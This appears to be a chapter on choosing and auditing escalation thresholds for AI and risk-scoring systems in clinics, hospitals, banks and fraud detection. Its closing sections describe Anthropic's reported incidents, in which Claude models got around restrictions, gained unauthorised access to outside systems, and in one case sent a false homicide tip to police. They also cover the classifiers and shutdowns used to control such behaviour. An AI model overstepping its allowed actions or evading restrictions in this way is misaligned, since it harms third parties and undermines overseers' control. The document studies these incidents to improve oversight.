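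A confidence threshold can fail when a model relies on a shortcut. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to rely on the tube to detect fluid. It can then rule out fluid with high confidence in a patient who has fluid but no tube, and who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. The threshold sends only low-confidence X-rays to a radiologist, so this one isn't sent. Jones and colleagues found that models trained to be about equally accurate for every group avoided most of the problem, but that training requires knowing which group each past case belongs to.

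Tuttle and colleagues' results for version 2 of the sepsis model show how unequal the errors can be at a threshold of 25.

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases caught | Stays without sepsis flagged | Flags that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 14% |

The model missed about two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and flagged nearly a third of the older patients without it. The young group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the model's true catch rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the rate for the middle group.

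An audit that compares only how well the model ranks patients can miss differences in the share of cases the threshold catches in each group. The AUROC was 0.87 for the youngest group and 0.86 for the middle one, but the catch rates were 35% and 59%. Wong and colleagues' fairness audit compared groups by AUROC and typical scores, and found no major differences that sepsis rates didn't explain. The audit would be more reassuring if it also reported catch rates and false alarms at the threshold each hospital used.

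A threshold can be right even when its error rates differ between groups. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the condition is, so groups with different rates of sepsis generally can't all have the same catch rate, the same false-alarm rate and equally reliable flags. An organisation has to decide which of these matters most. There is a strong argument for prioritising the catch rate for sepsis, because a missed case can kill. The hospital could lower the threshold for young patients with little harm, since the current one raises only about 60 false alarms in more than 7,500 of their stays. For accusations of fraud, the false-alarm rate matters more because innocent people suffer the consequences.

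### Thresholds set by the size of the team

Choosing a threshold to fit the review team becomes dangerous when managers then treat it as a judgement about what is safe.

US banks have to report suspicious transactions to the government, and many use software to find them. From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) explains that an account with a high risk score could escape review just because other accounts scored higher.

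When the number of reviews is capped, the threshold for review rises whenever there are more cases to find. If a bank can investigate 1,000 accounts a month and the number of suspicious accounts doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, it will miss at least half of them, but its reports will still show 1,000 alerts investigated.

U.S. Bank had good evidence that its threshold was too high. Its staff sampled alerts just below the threshold, and in November 2011 they concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they reviewed had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank stopped the sampling in April 2012. The bank had more than $340 billion in assets and about 30 investigators, and one employee's notes described the number of alerts investigated as "based solely on staffing levels".

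Managers also hid the caps from people who could have objected. The chief compliance officer removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive, and the bank took steps to avoid disclosing them to its regulator. A later review of only part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 late reports, on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million, whereas thirty more investigators would have cost $3 million a year, assuming $100,000 each.

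The clinic would make the same mistake if its managers told patients that drafts above 0.95 confidence were safe, when they had chosen 0.95 because seven clinicians couldn't review any more drafts. The managers should record both the threshold their risk tolerance requires and the one they can staff. The difference is a residual risk, and the people at the deployment gate should have to accept it openly or refuse it.

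### What needless escalation costs other people

The clinic counts a needless escalation as $4 of a clinician's time. The escalation may also burden the person whose case it is, but that burden doesn't appear in the clinic's budget.

False alarms can delay care. If the clinic holds flagged messages until a nurse has read them, 300 patients a day wait longer for no reason. Unless the nurses can tell which flags are most urgent, the five patients with emergencies wait behind them. In a hospital, false alarms can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Dutta and colleagues warn that the many flagged patients who never develop sepsis may be overtreated. Antibiotics can have serious side effects, and using them needlessly helps resistant bacteria spread.

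People can also lose their privacy and come under suspicion. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that a father in San Francisco had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child abuse. A person reviewed them without knowing why the father had taken them, and the company reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account, which held years of his emails and photographs.

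Wrongful suspicion is especially hard to correct when the suspected person doesn't know about it. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, because a warning would help real criminals. An innocent customer therefore has no chance to explain the transaction.

### When many false alarms are worth accepting

These costs can go into the decision rule. Let q be the chance that a case is real, L the loss that acting on it would prevent, r the cost of the review, and E the harm that a needless escalation does to the person concerned. Escalation is worthwhile when

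qL > r + (1 − q)E

which rearranges to

q > (r + E)/(L + E)

Suppose catching an emergency prevents a loss of $1 million. If a nurse reads each flagged message and calls the patient, r might be $4 and E might be $50 for the worry and lost time. The clinic should then escalate any message with at least a 1 in 18,500 chance of being an emergency. If the clinic sent an ambulance to every flagged patient without a review, E might be $2,000, partly because the crew couldn't help anyone else. The threshold would then rise to about 1 in 500.

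The clinic has to apply this test to the extra cases that a lower threshold adds. Moving from the low threshold to the very low one adds about 700 false alarms a day and only 0.2 emergencies, so about 1 in 3,500 of the extra flags is real. That rate justifies a telephone call, if the clinic has enough nurses and they stay attentive, but not an ambulance. The average for all flags at the very low threshold can mislead, because 1 in 203 is real, which seems high enough to justify sending ambulances.

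A quick check before a resource-intensive response avoids much of the problem. Wong and colleagues suggest having bedside nurses screen the sepsis model's alerts. At the clinic's low threshold, suppose nurses recognise 98% of the emergencies and wrongly pass on 10% of the false alarms. Ambulances would then go to about 35 patients a day, of whom nearly 5 would need one, but about 35 more emergencies would be missed each year.

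The evidence on sepsis fits this reasoning. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, and the median warning time in their study was 3.4 hours at a threshold of 9. Finding one sepsis case meant evaluating about nine patients. If each evaluation took a nurse five minutes, that would be 45 minutes of work for a chance to save a life. Giving all nine patients antibiotics would be much harder to justify, and the researchers found the model beneficial only where false alarms had minor consequences.

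Results from London suggest that sepsis alerts can be worth the trouble. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that patients flagged by an alert had 14% lower in-hospital mortality, in relative terms, and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. It doesn't report how many false alarms staff had to handle.

A wrongful accusation often does more harm than a missed false claim. Suppose that catching a false benefit claim saves the state $1,000, while wrongly accusing someone costs that person $5,000 in penalties, legal help and distress. Even if making an accusation costs the state nothing, it should be at least 83% sure before it accuses anyone. When Michigan reviewed its fully automated fraud findings, about 15% were right.

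## How can a threshold be checked after launch?

Michigan learned how often its fraud system was wrong only by reviewing old accusations. An organisation with an escalation path likewise has to review outputs that no person saw. Its reviewers find out whether the escalated outputs were right, but cases that should have been escalated and weren't will otherwise go unnoticed until somebody complains or is harmed.

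In what researchers call the selective labels problem, the decision about a case also determines whether anyone learns the truth about it. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome becomes known only if a worker screens the case in.

Suppose a fault leads the hypothetical clinic's assistant to draft replies telling patients with a lasting cough that they don't need to see a doctor, and it gives those drafts a confidence score of 0.98. The threshold is 0.95, so no clinician reads them. The clinicians' workload and the share of drafts they correct stay the same, so the managers see nothing unusual that month.

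### Sampling the replies nobody read

The remedy is for clinicians to check a random sample of the unreviewed replies. At a threshold of 0.95, 9,000 of the clinic's 10,000 daily replies go out without review. Suppose clinicians check 1,000 of these over a month and find 4 with an error that matters. That is 0.4%, or about 36 errors a day. With so few errors found, chance could easily have made the count two or eight, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 1%, or about 10 to 90 errors a day.

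So the clinic can't yet tell whether it is within its limit of 20, or whether the 60 predicted from its held-out data was accurate. If it finds 16 errors in 4,000 replies over four months, the estimate is still 36 a day, but the interval narrows to between 21 and 58. The clinic then has good evidence that it is over its limit, provided the error rate was steady during those months.

Checking 1,000 replies takes 50 hours, or two and a half hours a day over 20 working days. The replies have already gone out, so clinicians can check them when they are less busy, but a clinician who finds an error has to contact the patient. Clinicians miss errors here too. If they catch 90%, an estimate of 36 errors a day should be raised to 40.

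The clinic has to choose the replies at random, not because they look interesting. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) examines the NBA's published reviews of basketball referees' decisions late in games. The league lists a missed foul only if it considers the miss material. Outsiders don't know exactly how the league selects them, so they can't simply scale up the number listed to estimate the total.

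A random sample can still include more of the riskier replies. In the clinic's held-out data, 46 of the 60 missed cases had scores between 0.95 and 0.99, a band containing 2,000 of the 9,000 unread replies. If clinicians check 500 replies from that band and 500 from the other 7,000, they should find nearly twice as many errors as they would by drawing 1,000 from all the unread replies at random. But they then need to weight the results by the number of replies each group represents. If they find 12 errors in the band and 1 in the rest, the unweighted rate is 1.3%, which would mean 117 errors a day. The weighted estimate is 48 plus 14, or 62 errors a day.

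The same correction made a large difference in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026). Language models had labelled each task in a cybersecurity benchmark by whether its materials were consistent. Human reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 tasks without seeing the labels, and deliberately oversampled the categories with a reported fault. They found 2 wrong labels, a raw error rate of 2.2% but a weighted rate of 0.85%. They found no errors among 40 tasks that the models had passed. The researchers rightly didn't treat this as proof that there were none, since a sample of 40 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

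An organisation can use a small first sample to decide where more checking would help most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audited a language model's labels on LinkedIn data. It estimated that the model made 22 misses for every false positive and that misses caused about 91% of the resulting bias, so its method sent the next round of checks to records the model hadn't flagged. For the model combined with a rule about location, the ratio was under 3 to 1, and the method split the next round between flagged and unflagged records.

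### What the usual measures can hide

An organisation should track several measures together, because each can look healthy while something is going wrong.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate: the share of outputs that go to a person | A sudden change in the model, the users or the trigger | A fall looks like progress, but the model may only have become more confident |
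| Overturn rate: the share of escalated outputs that reviewers change or reject | Whether the trigger is finding real errors | A low rate can come from a good model or an inattentive reviewer |
| Time to decision | Backlogs and rushed reviews | A short average can hide a few urgent cases that waited for hours |
| Errors in the unreviewed sample | Missed cases | Small numbers vary by chance, and reviewers overlook some errors |
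| Complaints and appeals | Harms that nobody thought to test for | People complain only if they know that something went wrong |

Complaints are especially easy to misread. A patient who receives false reassurance about a cough may be grateful for the quick reply and not complain. In Michigan, silence from people accused of fraud didn't mean they were guilty. A rise in complaints can be a good sign if the clinic has just added a button for reporting problems. It is better to treat each complaint as a lead and search for similar replies than to treat the total as an error rate.

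No one can interpret the overturn rate without a second measurement. Suppose the clinic's rate falls from 12.6% to 5%, so that clinicians now correct 50 of the 1,000 drafts escalated each day. Here are two explanations, assuming clinicians never change a sound draft.

| | The model has improved | The reviewers have stopped paying attention |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts among 1,000 | 56 | 140 |
| Wrong drafts that clinicians correct | 50 | 50 |
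| Wrong drafts that clinicians approve | 6 | 90 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 200 | About 180 | About 71 |

Managers can tell whether the model has improved or clinicians are missing more errors before patients come to harm only by using seeded test cases, which are drafts with known errors that the clinic adds to the queue. If clinicians still catch 180 of the month's 200 test cases, the managers can believe that the model is better. If clinicians catch 71, the managers should look at workload and the review screen before they change the threshold.

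Seeded errors may differ from real ones, so a second reading is worth adding. Another clinician could read 50 approved drafts a month without knowing that a colleague had approved them, much as the CyberGym reviewers worked without seeing the labels. If the second clinician often finds real errors, the seeded cases are probably too easy.

### When a threshold goes stale

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong even if nobody changes it. The most obvious cause is an update from the supplier, and suppliers may not announce every update. The clinic can check for this by running the same 500 old messages through the assistant each week. If the share scoring above 0.95 jumps from 90% to 94%, a change in what patients write can't be the reason, because the messages are the same. On a normal day, that jump would let about 400 more drafts skip review.

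Users change too. Suppose a neighbouring practice closes and its patients, mostly older people on several medicines, add 900 unread replies a day. If 2% of those replies are wrong, the clinic has 18 more missed cases a day, but its overall error rate rises only from 0.4% to about 0.55%. A monthly sample of 1,000 would probably not show that increase, so the clinic should sample the new patients separately.

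Changes in the review team can do as much damage. If experienced clinicians leave and the team's catch rate drops from 90% to 70%, it approves 42 of the 140 errors it receives each day instead of 14. Another 28 wrong replies then reach patients each day, even though the software hasn't changed.

Small shifts call for a new test of the threshold. Some events should send the whole system back to the deployment gate:

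- a new model version, or a major change to its instructions or tools
- a new group of patients, a new language or a new subject
- a catch rate on seeded cases below the level that the last gate decision assumed
- new medical guidance or a new legal duty
- a serious incident, or a near-miss of a kind that nobody had listed
- an error rate in the unreviewed sample that is clearly above the limit
- a fixed date, such as the anniversary of the last decision, if nothing else has happened

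The clinic may also learn of a fault from another clinic before its own patients are affected, since NIST suggests sharing reports of errors and near-misses with organisations that run similar systems.

### Changing a threshold safely

If the managers want to lower the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 to save time, they should first write down the reason and the expected effect, then replay past cases under the new setting. A replay is easy when the threshold is being lowered, because clinicians have already read every draft that would now skip review. If 400 drafts a day score between 0.90 and 0.95, and clinicians correct 27 of them, the change would save 20 hours of reviewing but let 27 more wrong replies reach patients. At $4 a review and $200 an error, the clinic would save $1,600 and lose $5,400 each day.

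Raising the threshold to 0.97 is harder to evaluate. Nobody has read the extra drafts that would go to clinicians, so a replay shows the added workload but not the errors that the reviews would catch. The random sample of unread replies provides an estimate of those errors, which is another reason to start sampling on the first day.

If the replay looks good, the next step is to run the old and new settings side by side on live messages. The software records what each would do, but only the old one takes effect. Clinicians judge only the drafts on which the two settings disagree, or a random sample of them. A few weeks of this can reveal problems that didn't show up in the old data, such as a new kind of message or many extra reviews on Monday mornings.

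Someone with the authority to accept the risk then approves the change. That person shouldn't be the manager whose budget pays for the reviewers. The record should include the old and new values, the reason, the test results, the approver's name and a date for checking whether the forecast was right. The clinic should set up the software so that no one can change the threshold alone.

A clinician on duty may need to make a threshold stricter immediately, and can get approval afterwards. Making it looser can wait.

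### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Sometimes the right response is to stop the system altogether. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes actions Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude gets around a restriction when it should stop. The company judged that they had "minimal real-world impact".

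The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip that falsely claimed to recall someone "matching the description", though the page didn't contain a description.

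The police website's records listed the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police and press accounts say Anthropic notified the department on 7 October, while the company's report gives 8 October. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

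Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. But another nine or ten days passed between the discovery and the call to the police, and Anthropic says it shared the finding as soon as it finished its technical review. Utah's pilots must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, which means giving notice first and finishing the analysis later. That order would have been better here too, since a false lead in a murder case can waste investigators' time every day until someone corrects it.

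Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Intent matters for judging the model's character, but a stop trigger shouldn't depend on it. The useful signal was that a form was about to go to a real organisation outside the company. Ordinary software can detect that before anything is sent, without a confidence score or knowing the model's motives. A rule could have held every submission to an outside site for approval and blocked any to the police or emergency services. Even a daily list of the sites that had received data would have given someone a chance to notice a police tip line the next morning.

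Holding every form for a person to review would make this test very slow, because filling in forms is an obvious example task. Running the test on copies of websites would solve this problem. Using the live internet made the test more realistic but put strangers at risk.

A random sample would probably not have found the tip. If one test record in 100,000 contains such an act, checking 1,000 at random gives about a 1% chance of finding one. Sampling is good for estimating how common an error is, but catching rare and serious acts requires rules that cover every case.

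### Searching in the wrong place

Anthropic had already learned that a search can easily miss cases. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a set-up mistake connected the tests to the open internet. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 records of Claude's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff came across those records in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

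The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A simple filter for signs of internet access passed 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, to Claude for a closer look. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is a two-stage escalation path and, as usual, it would miss any incidents in the 98% of records that weren't escalated. Checking a random sample of those records would help show how many incidents the filter missed.

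Finding the known incidents again is reassuring, but it tests the search only on cases Anthropic already had. The false tip came to light 19 days after the company published these results. It was a milder and quite different kind of act, and a search for break-ins could easily miss a politely worded form.

### Stopping and restarting

By late August Anthropic had a stop trigger for some of this behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment, probing it aggressively or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action first is right, because a person who gets only an alert may read it after the damage is done. But the trigger probably wouldn't have caught the false tip even if it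 had been running in July, because the model had internet access by design and used an ordinary public form.

In October the company went further and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A shutdown this broad makes sense when nobody knows how many other tests have the same gap, but tests without live access may reveal less about how a model behaves on real websites.

Access is to stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is good that the company stated any criterion for restoring access, but "reliably" is vague. Anthropic's new tools blocked all of the described cases in testing. Those cases were already known, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools will handle behaviors the company hasn't anticipated.

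A firmer criterion would be numerical. For example, if the tools blocked all of 300 new, varied attempts on copies of websites, the miss rate would probably be below 1%. The criterion would also need to limit how many harmless actions the tools may block. Someone who doesn't run the evaluations should decide whether the company has met the criterion. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but argued that it underlines the need for independent verification.

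Access could then return in steps, starting with a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to take part. A person would approve every outgoing form until the tools had a track record on live sites, and access would close again if any submission got past the tools.
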